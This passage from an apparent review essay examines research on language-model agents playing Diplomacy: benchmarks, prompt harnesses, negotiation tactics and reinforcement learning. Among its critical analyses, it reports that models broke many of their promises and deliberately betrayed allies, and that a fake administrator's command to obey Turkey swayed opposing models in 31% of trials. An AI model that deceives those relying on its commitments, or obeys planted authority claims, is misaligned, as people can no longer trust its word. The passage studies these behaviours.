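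Missing information about other players' orders could be a bigger problem, because orders are the only way to communicate in no-press games. The social-reasoning template that Guan and colleagues published lists each country's territories and units but not its latest orders, although their formal description gives the agent both. An agent re-created by following the template literally would not see, for example, that a neighbour had just supported one of its units. DipLLM's prompt includes the last orders of all seven players.

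The backbone and the memory are stronger candidates. Guan and colleagues tested Richelieu with four backbones, comparing its win rate with Cicero's before and after self-play. These were full-press games, so the figures are only a rough guide to no-press play.

| Backbone | Win rate relative to Cicero before self-play | After self-play | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | -1.5 | +0.7 | 2.2 |
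| Llama 3 | -2.3 | about 0 | 2.3 |
| Spark Desk | -3.0 | -0.7 | 2.3 |
| ERNIE Bot | -4.0 | -1.6 | 2.4 |

Self-play raised every model's win rate by about the same amount, and without it even the GPT-4 version won less often than Cicero. If the re-created agent ran on Llama 3 and had no memory from self-play, its win rate should have been about 2.3 percentage points below Cicero's. Cicero won 6% to 7% of games per seat in the main full-press experiment, so the agent would have been clearly weaker but would still have won about two thirds as often.

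The model's size could widen the gap. Llama 3 came in versions with eight and 70 billion parameters, but Guan and colleagues refer only to "Llama 3". Their opening prompt describes the map as a matrix of adjacent regions. For 75 provinces, a full matrix has 5,625 entries, and a small model could easily look up the wrong one. DipLLM avoids this problem because its candidate lists already contain possible moves.

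The most important difference may be how the agent writes its orders, because good sub-goals are of little use if the agent can't turn them into working orders. The published templates for Richelieu cover the set-up, the social reasoning and the sub-goals with reflection, but not the choice of orders. Anyone who rebuilds the agent from the paper has to design that step or find it in the released code. If Xu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and asked for all the orders at once, their baseline had the same output format as the version that scored 0.2% in the ablation.

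If only DipLLM received short lists of plausible orders, the comparison with Prompt tested the lists as well as the training. If Prompt received them too, its weakness is more surprising, because Llama scored 9.9% against six DipNets when it had the lists but used no social reasoning. In that case, the extra reasoning steps might even have made the small model worse.

It is unclear from the available evidence which of these causes mattered most. A smaller backbone, an empty memory and a poor order format could easily have combined to weaken the agent, and one-against-six games would then have made the weakness more visible than mixed games did. Researchers could test this by entering the original Richelieu, with GPT-4 and its full memory, in the one-against-six games that the Prompt baseline played. If it did well, they could replace the backbone, the memory and the order format one at a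 time until its score fell sharply.

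## AI Diplomacy: general models playing from prompts alone

Duffy and colleagues published the prompts they gave to general-purpose models, whereas Xu and colleagues don't describe theirs. Duffy and colleagues also published the software that runs the games. They released the work in 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference, in March 2026. Their harness, which connects a model to the game, lets an ordinary chat model play full-press Diplomacy without further training. Even models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, can finish a game.

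### What the models read and write

The first version gave the models long tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Duffy (2025) recalls in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that games froze and the models seemed to act at random, often breaking the rules. Sam Paech, one of the developers, asked whether a person could play from that text. A person clearly couldn't, so the team rewrote the tables as plain summaries of who controls what and which moves matter.

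The new text has an entry for each territory the player holds. For an Italian army in Venice, the entry lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that Italy doesn't own, with a path to each. The program calculates paths separately for armies and fleets. The published example wrongly lists Tyrolia as a supply centre. If the real prompts contain the same mistake, some models may have used turns trying to capture Tyrolia as a supply centre.

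Each turn in the benchmark begins with three rounds of negotiation, in which all seven models write messages at the same time. Each model then summarises the talks, updates its goals and labels every other power as enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or ally. It also writes down its plans and whether it intends to keep its agreements. These notes go into a private diary.

To choose orders, the model reads the position, its notes, the earlier orders and a list of possible orders. It writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the answer is late or invalid, the software prompts the model again and eventually defaults to having the unit hold.

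Playing "from prompts alone" therefore still involves a fair amount of scaffolding. The labels and goals resemble Richelieu's social reasoning and sub-goals, but the models don't search a memory of earlier games or criticise their plans in a separate step.

The prompts make cooperation harder than other parts of the game. They show which foreign units could support the model's own moves, but the list of possible orders omits support for other powers' units, which the instructions tell the model to work out itself. The instructions also warn that the model won't see the full negotiations when it chooses its orders, so it can easily miss an agreement that its summary omits.

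### The benchmark and its score

For the benchmark, each model played France in 20 full-press games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. Testing one model cost between $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for OpenAI's o3. Duffy and colleagues score each game as

$$\text{Score} = Y_{\text{alive}} + SC + \mathbf{1}_{\text{winner}}\,(Y_{\max} - Y_{\text{win}})$$

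Here $Y_{\text{alive}}$ is the year the model was eliminated, or the final year $Y_{\max}$ if it survived. $SC$ is its number of supply centres at that point, and the last term is a bonus for winning early. The published scores only make sense if years count from 1900, so that 1925 is worth 25 points.

| Result for France | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 10 + 0 | 10 |
| Survives with 3 centres | 25 + 3 | 28 |
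| Survives with 12 centres | 25 + 12 | 37 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 25 + 18 + 10 | 53 |

France starts with three centres, so a player who never moved and never lost a centre would score 28. A player who survived with an equal share of the 34 centres, about 4.9, would score 29.9.

### Scores of the 2025 models

The models all date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so these results are a record of that period.

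| Model | Score | Score minus 25 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 16.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 14.5 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 6.1 |
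| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 4.4 |

The error ranges are almost certainly 95% intervals, because reading them that way reproduces the reported p-value of 0.79 for the difference between o3 and Kimi-K2. Twenty games aren't enough to rank the top six models, since even the 3.1-point gap between o3 and Llama 3.3 is only about 1.5 standard errors. But Llama 3.3 leads Command A by 5.3 points, or 3.7 standard errors, so the benchmark separates the top six from the bottom five.

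The weakest models, Gemma and Mistral-Small, probably never won a game. A win is worth at least 43 points, so even one in 20 games would have made their ranges wider than they are. They can't have suffered many early eliminations either, since those would also have widened the ranges. Gemma seems to have survived almost every game with four or five centres, which suggests that its opponents rarely put France under much pressure.

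Diplomacy scores correlate with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers (r = 0.65), but more than half of the variation in scores remains unexplained. Size is also an imperfect predictor, because Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did at least as well as Qwen3 with 235 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, however, the larger model scored 3.8 points higher than the smaller one, a difference of about three standard errors.

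### Invalid orders and games without messages

For most models, the number of rejected orders (6% to 14% of the total) grew with the number of units. If errors were independent, a player with ten units and a 10% error rate would get at least one order wrong in 65% of turns. But o3 and o3-pro made hardly any more errors as they gained units, which is an advantage late in a game. Many legal orders also failed. Only about half of the support orders succeeded, and some of those that failed supported moves that no unit was making.

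Other players stayed unusually friendly towards o3 even when it had a large army, so Duffy and colleagues had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages. Without them, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1 (p = 0.021).

The 2.45-point change in the lead between games with and without messages could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that messages affected the lead. The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.5 points for the lead with messages and 1.3 for the lead without them, which gives the change a standard error of about 2.8. An effect of messages is plausible, but testing for it would take more games and more than two models.

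### Replaying a single turn

Complete games are expensive, and their results vary a lot. For some experiments, Duffy and colleagues froze a game at one turn and replayed that turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. This method, which they call Critical State Analysis, uses about an eightieth of the tokens needed for the same number of full games to 1930, and 120 replays cost less than $10.

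In one set of replays, Devstral-Small played all seven powers while the researchers changed the prompt. Three changes increased the share of orders that succeeded:

- repeating the possible moves in a short list, although the longer text already contained them
- explaining support orders and adding 12 examples
- leaving out the orders from earlier turns

All three together worked best. The examples had little effect on support orders, which they were meant to improve, and mostly helped with moves.

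These changes contain hardly any strategic advice, so they are fairly good evidence that the presentation of the game had been limiting the model. But an order can succeed without being useful. For instance, a move to an empty province far from the front nearly always succeeds.

Duffy and colleagues left out earlier orders because models tended to be influenced by their previous orders. Doing so may well produce cleaner orders for one turn, but earlier orders also show who has attacked whom and who has kept their promises. Without that history, a model might trust the wrong neighbour over the course of a game, which a test on a single turn can't reveal.

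The researchers used the same method to study persuasion. In a prepared position, every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation turn to change their minds. Three models played Turkey, using six methods of persuasion with 20 trials each, while Mistral-Small played the other powers. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded in 31%.

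A success meant only that another power stopped labelling Turkey an enemy. The experiment didn't measure whether that power then attacked Turkey less, which is what matters in a game. It also tested persuasion on just one small model. No humans played in these games, but *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares models' negotiation with that of humans.

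### Telling the models to attack

The most obvious weakness in the early games was passivity. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues revised the prompts three times to make the models more aggressive:

| Prompt | Main change | Mistral-Small's hold orders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 58.9% |
| V1 | Support your own attacks first, then those of allies | 45.8% |
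| V2 | Take risks, because even a failed attack ties down the enemy | 40.8% |
| V3 | Holding never wins, and every plan must name centres to capture | 24.1% |

The more aggressive prompts also led to more wins. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the baseline prompts. With V3 it won nine of ten and captured nearly twice as many centres. A difference in wins this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But Mistral-Small, a model of the same size, apparently won none of its 20 benchmark games, so these ten-game tests may have used different conditions, such as a later final year.

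Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* calls the prompt revisions "coaching". The aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 from an easy opponent into a strong one, while Claude Sonnet 4 did well without it. Model rankings therefore depend on the prompt, and a model that does badly with one set of instructions may need different ones.

Much of the strategy in V3 came from the people who wrote it, who had seen the models hold too often and told them to stop. The advice is mostly sound, since a unit that supports a neighbour defends its own province just as well as one that holds. But the models still had to decide where to attack and write orders that worked. The wins show that Devstral-Small could do this well enough to beat its opponents once told what to aim for, but not that it could have found the aim itself.

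Duffy and colleagues argue that V3 also improved execution, because more moves succeeded and Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18%. These gains are hard to interpret because V3 combined the aggressive language with more examples of support orders. Moves may also have succeeded more often because the models entered more undefended provinces.

Mistral-Small's orders under V3 make that explanation more likely. Moves made up 66.1% of them and holds 24.1%, which leaves less than 10% for supports and convoys. With so little support, a player mainly gains undefended provinces. That works well against passive opponents, but a stronger player would take the provinces the attackers had left empty. Giving all seven players the V3 prompt would be a simple first test of how much of the advantage depends on passive opponents.

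The baseline prompts already included instructions to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds, and they took months to optimise, according to the appendix. Duffy and colleagues nonetheless describe them as minimal and say they used them in the benchmark to capture out-of-the-box performance. The benchmark therefore measures how well models play with some strategic advice, while the revisions test the effect of giving them more advice in more forceful terms.

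Passive play may not be limited to older or smaller models. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.4 stayed at five centres for 13 phases in a row.

### Broken promises

The media company Every launched AI Diplomacy with an article whose subtitle said the best models learned to lie and betray. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from France's messages, and another compared them with France's next orders. On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises.

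The table shows the share of each kind of promise that was broken. The last two columns give overall shares calculated from the published rates, the first using each model's own mix of promises and the second using equal numbers of each kind.

| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | Own mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 34.2% | 38.7% |
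| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | 46.2% | 51.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |

The models broke promises at different rates partly because they made different kinds of promises. Almost half of Kimi-K2's promises were about joint attacks, and every model often broke promises of that kind. With an equal mix of promise types, Kimi-K2's rate is only 1.7 points higher than Mistral-Small's. Gemini 2.5 Flash remains the most reliable, and it scored nearly as well as Kimi-K2 in the benchmark, so this small sample gives little reason to think that breaking promises helped a model win.

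All four models broke promises of support and joint attack far more often than promises of defence or neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood which promises would limit them most strategically and broke those. A simpler explanation is that a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires one exact order, so a player who chose orders at random would show the same pattern.

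The harness makes such failures more likely because its list of possible orders omits support for other powers. A model can also lose track of an agreement when it summarises the talks, or write the order incorrectly so that the unit holds instead. The judge would count all of these as broken promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues also noted in their study of Cicero that a broken commitment can be an honest mistake.

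Some promises are impossible to keep under the game's rules. In one game, o3 demanded that Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, disband its last fleet during the autumn movement phase. Kimi-K2 agreed, but the rules don't allow a disband order in that phase. Both models seem to have missed this rule, so it is hard to call this a betrayal.

How GPT-4o identified promises probably inflated the rates too. It was instructed to look for phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as well as conditional offers. If France proposed a joint attack, Italy refused and France did something else, the second judge could report a broken promise, because its prompt contains France's promises and actions but not Italy's reply.

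Duffy and colleagues checked the judging on 50 messages and found 84% agreement, with a kappa of 0.5. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so these figures imply that the judges would have agreed 68% of the time by chance alone. All three judges were GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so they could agree on the same mistake. A comparison with human judges would be more convincing.

Broken promises of neutrality are better evidence of betrayal, because a model usually has to act to break one. Models broke these promises at rates of 10.4% to 29.9%, well below the overall rates. A model that broke one may still have forgotten it or changed its mind after making it.

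To show that a promise was false from the start, we need evidence of what the player planned when making it. *AI Deception* (2023) gives an example from Cicero, which made an alliance with England after planning with Germany to betray England. In AI Diplomacy, Kimi-K2 invaded Italy after Italy had given in to its demands, and it explained its reasons in its diary. The published diary passage shows that the attack was deliberate, but it doesn't mention the agreement or show that Kimi-K2 had intended to break it from the start.

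The diaries could be used much more systematically. After each negotiation, the models already write down whether they intend to fulfil their agreements, but the judge never sees these notes. Comparing them with the orders would separate promises that a model planned to break from those it planned to keep but didn't. This would be an imperfect test of intent, since what a model writes may not determine its orders.

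Newer experiments outside Diplomacy suggest that many broken promises would still be hard to classify. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) examined 20,428 cases in which models broke promises in simpler games, and most models' written reasoning usually showed little awareness that they were breaking them. In the nuclear-crisis simulation of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models declared an action before choosing one, and their choices matched their declarations about 70% of the time. This measure is less ambiguous because nobody has to infer the promise from a conversation.

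### Does strategic reasoning emerge without training?

Duffy and colleagues conclude that strategic reasoning arises naturally from large-scale language modelling and needs no special training. Part of their evidence is that even small models can finish games. This is weak support, because the software lists most legal orders, retries failed answers and lets units hold if the retries also fail. A program that picked random orders from the list would finish games too, and the paper doesn't report how such a program would score.

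The differences between models are stronger evidence. o3 beat Gemma by almost 12 points, which wouldn't have happened if the scores were mostly luck. Better general models seem to play better Diplomacy without any training on the game beyond whatever their ordinary training text contained. But the benchmark rewards several skills at once, and o3 could have gained much of its lead by making fewer mistakes with large armies and holding less often. Neither requires planning far ahead or predicting what other players will do.

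The AAAI version says that strategic reasoning appears only above a certain level of capacity, but may level off in fairly small models. It bases the second claim on Diplomacy scores, which differ less between models than scores on ordinary language tests do. At least part of this is due to the scoring rule, which gives every survivor 25 points. o3's total score is 1.4 times Gemma's, but 3.7 times Gemma's without those 25 points. The table also doesn't show a clear capacity threshold, since it includes few models that differ only in size.

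The paper also claims that the models developed sophisticated timing for betrayals and adapted to the strength of their opponents. The main example of adaptation is Kimi-K2, which bullied Devstral-Small's Italy but gave up Constantinople when o3 demanded it. However, Kimi-K2 was playing a dominant France in the first game and a Turkey under attack in the second, and this difference could explain its behaviour without any adaptation to its opponent. Having Kimi-K2 play the same position against each model would help to settle this.

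The biggest gap is the lack of strong opponents. The benchmark measures how well a model exploits six copies of Devstral-Small when playing France, one of the best starting positions. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only France, stopped games at 1925 and used opponents that may not represent the full range of play. They also didn't include DipNet, Cicero or any other program built for Diplomacy, so we can't tell from their scores whether prompted models had caught up with trained ones. The harness runs on Paquette's game engine, so it should be fairly easy to test the same models in no-press games against six copies of DipNet, with each model playing all seven powers in turn.

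## Fine-tuning on human negotiation messages

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compares prompted and fine-tuned models by the messages they write, whereas DipLLM learned from orders and the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues scored games. Li, Ng and colleagues sorted messages into eight tactics, checked which tactics are associated with success in human games, and fine-tuned three models on messages from players who were gaining ground.

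### Eight tactics

The categories come from *It Takes Two to Negotiate* (Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng, 2023), a study of human Diplomacy messages. They follow Aristotle's three modes of persuasion: ethos (credibility), logos (reasoning) and pathos (emotion). The examples below are from the two papers.

| Tactic | Mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Ethos | "Make sure you don't move Munich so that it can take my support." |
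| Sharing information | Ethos | "That's not what Austria said to England" |
| Reasoning | Logos | "If you took Marseilles, I would be stronger against England" |
| Rapport | Pathos | "Let's keep it between you and me!" |
| Apology | Pathos | "Ha! So sorry!! I meant that for France!" |
| Personal thoughts | Pathos | "So I'm in a bit of a spot." |
| Compliment or greeting | Pathos | "Good day to you Germany!" |
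| Reassurance | Pathos | "I promise I'll never let you down" |

A message can use several tactics at once, and the boundaries between tactics are unclear. Jaidka and colleagues list "You are my favorite" as reassurance, while Li and colleagues list it as a compliment. The labelling instructions also describe compliments, apologies, reassurance and personal thoughts as ways of building rapport, so these four overlap with rapport by definition.

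### Checking the judge

People find these labels hard to apply. When Jaidka and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 16,000 sentences, only one of four labels met their standard for reliability. They then had five trained linguists relabel a smaller set. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model read each message and answer yes or no for each tactic.

To check the judge, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable than kappa for labels that rarely apply. The three agreed reasonably well with one another (0.68 on average). The researchers then tried three small models with four prompts each. Qwen3-8B came closest to the human labels when its prompt included the full instructions and examples. The models' labels generally matched the researchers' labels better than crowd workers' labels did.

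However, AC1 can be high even when a judge misses every instance of a rare tactic. Suppose that six of the 128 messages contained an apology and the judge found none of them. It would still agree with the humans on the other 122 messages, giving an AC1 of 0.95 but a kappa of zero. Apologies and compliments were among the rarest labels, and the judges scored highest on them. A table of sample messages labels one as containing an apology, although it only praises an alliance.

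The judge is probably accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of messages, at least for common tactics such as discussing moves. But the researchers checked it only on short human messages from another set of games, and its errors may differ on the longer, more formal messages that models write.

### Tactics and success in 4,000 human games

Li and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to label the messages from 4,000 games on webDiplomacy. The site's administrator had selected games with more than three experienced, reasonably successful players and no missed turns. For each player and year, the researchers compared the use of each tactic with the number of supply centres gained or lost.

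All eight tactics were associated with larger gains. But players who write more use more of every tactic (the number of sentences correlated with each at 0.83 or higher), so the researchers also ran a regression that included all eight tactics and message length.

| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Regression coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
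| Sharing information | 0.18 | -0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | -0.18 |
| Apology | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | 0.15 | -0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.13 | -0.05 |

The correlations are modest, with even the highest accounting for less than 6% of the variation in yearly gains. The coefficients probably refer to standardised counts, since half a supply centre per extra message would be impossibly large. If so, a player who discusses moves one standard deviation more than average gains about half a centre more that year.

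Once the regression accounts for length and the other tactics, only game moves and rapport have clearly positive coefficients. Li and colleagues conclude that ethos and logos work best and that players are sceptical of pathos, but their table doesn't support this. Reasoning, the only logos tactic, has a negative coefficient, and rapport, a pathos tactic, has the second-highest.

A reassuring message usually counts as rapport too, so the regression mostly compares reassurance with other kinds of rapport. The negative figure for reassurance therefore doesn't mean that reassuring an ally makes a player lose supply centres either.

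The ranking also depends on the measure. The paper also reports Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Apologies rank first by this measure (0.38) and game moves last (0.28). One possible reason is that nearly everyone who writes messages discusses moves, so whether a player discusses them is less informative than how often they do.

Li and colleagues also tried to use the tactics and length of messages to predict whether a player would gain centres. Their models were right about 61% of the time, compared with their baseline of 50%. But the reported precision and recall imply that players gained centres in 46% of cases. Always predicting "no gain" would then be right 54% of the time, so the tactics and message length improved accuracy by about seven percentage points.

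Finally, they compared each game's winner with a randomly chosen loser when both held the same number of supply centres. With five centres, eventual winners used 20.0 tactics a year and losers used 12.5. With six, winners used 17.9 and losers 11.2. The differences were statistically significant from four to eight centres. These totals combine all eight tactics, so they mainly show that eventual winners write more rather than differently.

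### Do the tactics cause the gains?

A player who is doing well has more units and therefore more moves to discuss. Neighbours also have more reason to write to a rising power than to one about to be eliminated, and a losing player may stop writing. Good players might both negotiate more and give better orders. Comparing players with the same number of centres removes some of these differences, but not differences in skill, in the power played or in how exposed the position is.

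In their smaller set of games, Jaidka and colleagues found that a model that used only each player's place in the network of messages could pick the more successful of two players 64% of the time. A model that also used scores and tactics was right 79% of the time. So whom a player talks to may matter as well as what the player writes.

They also found that recipients were less likely to believe friendly messages, other things being equal. This can be consistent with the positive coefficient for rapport, since a player may doubt a friendly message and still find it useful to cooperate. But it is a reason not to assume that friendliness works by creating trust. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that warmth was consistently associated with better results for AI negotiators outside Diplomacy, but this also doesn't show that warmth caused them.

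Experiments are better evidence, and the closest one in Diplomacy gives little sign that messages alone help much. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) used Cicero as an adviser in 12 games with 41 human players. On every turn, the software randomly gave each player suggested messages, suggested orders, both or neither. Players with both kinds of advice gained the most centres, while those with only suggested messages did slightly worse than average.

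Gu and colleagues assigned the advice at random, so better players can't have been more likely to choose it. But newcomers accepted only 6.3% of the suggested messages and experienced players 3.4%, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of reading Cicero's suggestions. The experiment also didn't vary the tactics.

A more direct test would have one agent choose its orders as usual and randomly vary the style of its messages. If more rapport led to more support from other players when the proposals stayed the same, the tactic itself would probably be the cause.

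### How prompted models differ from humans

Li and colleagues next took 1,000 negotiation phases from the human games and had models write a reply in place of one player. They gave the model the conversation, the previous orders, and every player's centres and units, and told it to get the other player to make moves that would help its own position.

The researchers tested three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral's Magistral with 24 billion parameters, and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. They summarised each model's style as an average over the set of phases $\mathcal{P}$:

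$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \frac{\mathbf{f}_p}{n_p}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_p$ is a list of eight numbers, 1 for each tactic that appears in phase $p$ and 0 for each that doesn't, and $n_p$ is the number of sentences. They then measured how far this average was from the human one by straight-line distance and by cosine distance, which compares only the proportions of the tactics.

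Magistral was closest to the humans and the R1-trained Llama was furthest, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than the humans did. In the sample messages, humans tease, complain and hedge ("lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you"), while the models tend to praise the partnership and propose further coordination.

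Li and colleagues suggest that training on reasoning may make a model's style less human. But Magistral is a reasoning model too, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation.

The measure also penalises long messages. If a human proposes a move in one sentence, the message scores 1 for game moves, while a model's five-sentence message with the same proposal scores 0.2. The models' sample messages are often longer than the human ones, so some of the straight-line distance may reflect length rather than tactics. The cosine distance is less sensitive to length.

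The results also may not apply to stronger models. In *PieArena* (2026), a set of negotiation exercises from a business-school course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students. This suggests that the weaknesses of models with 8 to 24 billion parameters may be a poor guide to how larger models perform, although *PieArena* did not test Diplomacy or human style.

### Training on the messages of successful players

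For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues selected 18,420 dialogue turns from phases in which a player's supply-centre count rose. They treated these turns as examples of effective negotiation, but some of the players would have gained centres whatever they wrote. Early in the game, for example, most powers can take neutral centres next to their home territory.

All three models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and LoRA, the method also used to train DipLLM. Each model learned to reproduce the human reply to another player's message. The reported settings imply only about 130 updates per pass through the data, and the learning rate was rising for the first 100 updates. The training was therefore rather light, unless it ran for many passes.

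After training, the models' tactics were closer to those of humans on average. The models improved most in rapport, compliments and apologies, but clear gaps remained in personal thoughts and reassurance. The R1-trained Llama moved furthest. Li and colleagues report that its cosine distance improved by 2.2%, compared with 0.7% for Magistral, which started closer to humans. Both improvements look small, although they describe Llama's as a substantial shift. They don't say whether they kept the 1,000 test phases out of the training data.

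As a second check, they counted words associated with each mode of persuasion, such as emotional words for pathos and causal words for logos.

| Model | Mode | Humans | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ethos | 0.317 | 0.455 | 0.438 |
| | Logos | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.270 |
| | Pathos | 0.184 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Magistral | Ethos | 0.317 | 0.505 | 0.513 |
| | Logos | 0.253 | 0.181 | 0.176 |
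| | Pathos | 0.184 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| R1-trained Llama | Ethos | 0.317 | 0.630 | 0.642 |
| | Logos | 0.253 | 0.179 | 0.185 |
| | Pathos | 0.184 | 0.205 | 0.206 |

Llama's use of logos words moved almost halfway to the human rate, but its use of ethos words moved only about an eighth of the way. Magistral's use of both moved away from the human rates. No change exceeded 0.12 standard deviations.

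Even the direction of these changes is uncertain. The table's caption describes the values as "swapped between Base and LoRA" without explaining why. The paper reports that pathos in the R1-trained Llama moved towards the human level, which fits the numbers only if the two columns are reversed. The results are mixed on either reading, so the word counts provide little support for the change in tactics.

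### Human style and negotiating skill

None of the fine-tuned models played a full game. They wrote single replies and gave no orders, and no other player responded to what they wrote. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a more human style leads to more wins.

The judge is given only the message, so it can't distinguish a good proposal from an impossible one. After fine-tuning, the R1-trained Llama offered to move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St Petersburg, neither of which is possible in one turn. The researchers cite these proposals as a sign that the model had become more concrete, but a human ally would more likely conclude that the model didn't understand the map.

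The training format may encourage such mistakes. In the published template, each example contains a general instruction, the other player's message and the human reply, but no board position, so the model can learn how players phrase an offer but not how the offer depends on where the units are. Cicero's dialogue model received both the position and planned orders.

Imitation can also teach bad habits. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that supervised training made small models concede too much in one negotiation task and repeat themselves more in another. Choosing training messages from successful phases doesn't fully prevent this, since a player can gain centres despite sending a poor message.

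A better measure would use the recipient's orders. Li and colleagues give two examples from human games in which a player asked for certain moves and the other player made them, but they don't know what the recipient had already planned. Recording those plans in advance, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did, could show whether the fine-tuned models persuade people more often than the originals do, even without full games. To find out whether this persuasion wins games, researchers would still have to connect the models to something that chooses good orders.

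## Reinforcement learning from game results

Li, Ng and colleagues trained their models on messages from players who were gaining supply centres, whether or not the messages contributed to the gains. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the game and is trained on the results of its own choices, so it can learn moves that nobody has shown it. The evidence that this makes a language model good at Diplomacy is still limited, and much of it comes from one company.

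### Learning from a group of games

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model plays several games from the same starting point, and a program gives each game a reward $R$. The advantage of game $i$ in a group of $K$ games is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the games with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group.

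In an invented example, a model plays France in 1901 and samples four sets of opening orders. The reward is the number of centres France gains that year.

| Spring orders | Probability before | Centres gained | Advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris to Picardy, Marseilles to Spain, Brest to Mid-Atlantic | 10% | 3 | +1 | 12.9% |
| Paris to Burgundy, Marseilles to Spain, Brest to Mid-Atlantic | 30% | 2 | 0 | 31.6% |
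| Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, Brest to Mid-Atlantic | 20% | 2 | 0 | 21.1% |
| All units hold | 40% | 1 | -1 | 34.5% |

The update multiplies each probability by $e^{0.2A}$, where 0.2 is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. The two average openings become slightly more likely because holding has lost probability. Duffy and colleagues had to tell their models to stop holding, whereas this model would learn to stop from game results.

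If all four openings had gained two centres, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. It also can't learn from an opening it never tries. A set of orders with a probability of one in 1,000 has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 games.

### Which orders deserve the credit?

The example is unrealistically easy because it links one set of orders to a result a few months later. Over a longer game, France might gain centres because Italy attacked Austria, and a good French plan might fail because England broke a promise.

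Suppose an order gains France half a centre on average, and France's final centre count has a standard deviation of two. If France gives the order in eight games of a group of 16, the standard error of the estimated gain is one centre, twice the gain itself. The gain would reach two standard errors with about 256 games, split the same way.

*MARSHAL* (2025), a method for training language models on several games, points out that plain GRPO also gives every token in a multi-turn game the same advantage. If the game goes well, a clever support order in 1901 and a pointless message in 1903 both become more likely. Rewarding each captured centre doesn't solve this if the program adds up the rewards before comparing games.

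### Choosing opponents

The simplest solution is to train against an opponent that doesn't change. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as a fixed opponent in a bargaining task, partly because the same behaviour then earns similar rewards throughout training. A fixed opponent also avoids the degenerate patterns of play that two models can settle into when they learn together.

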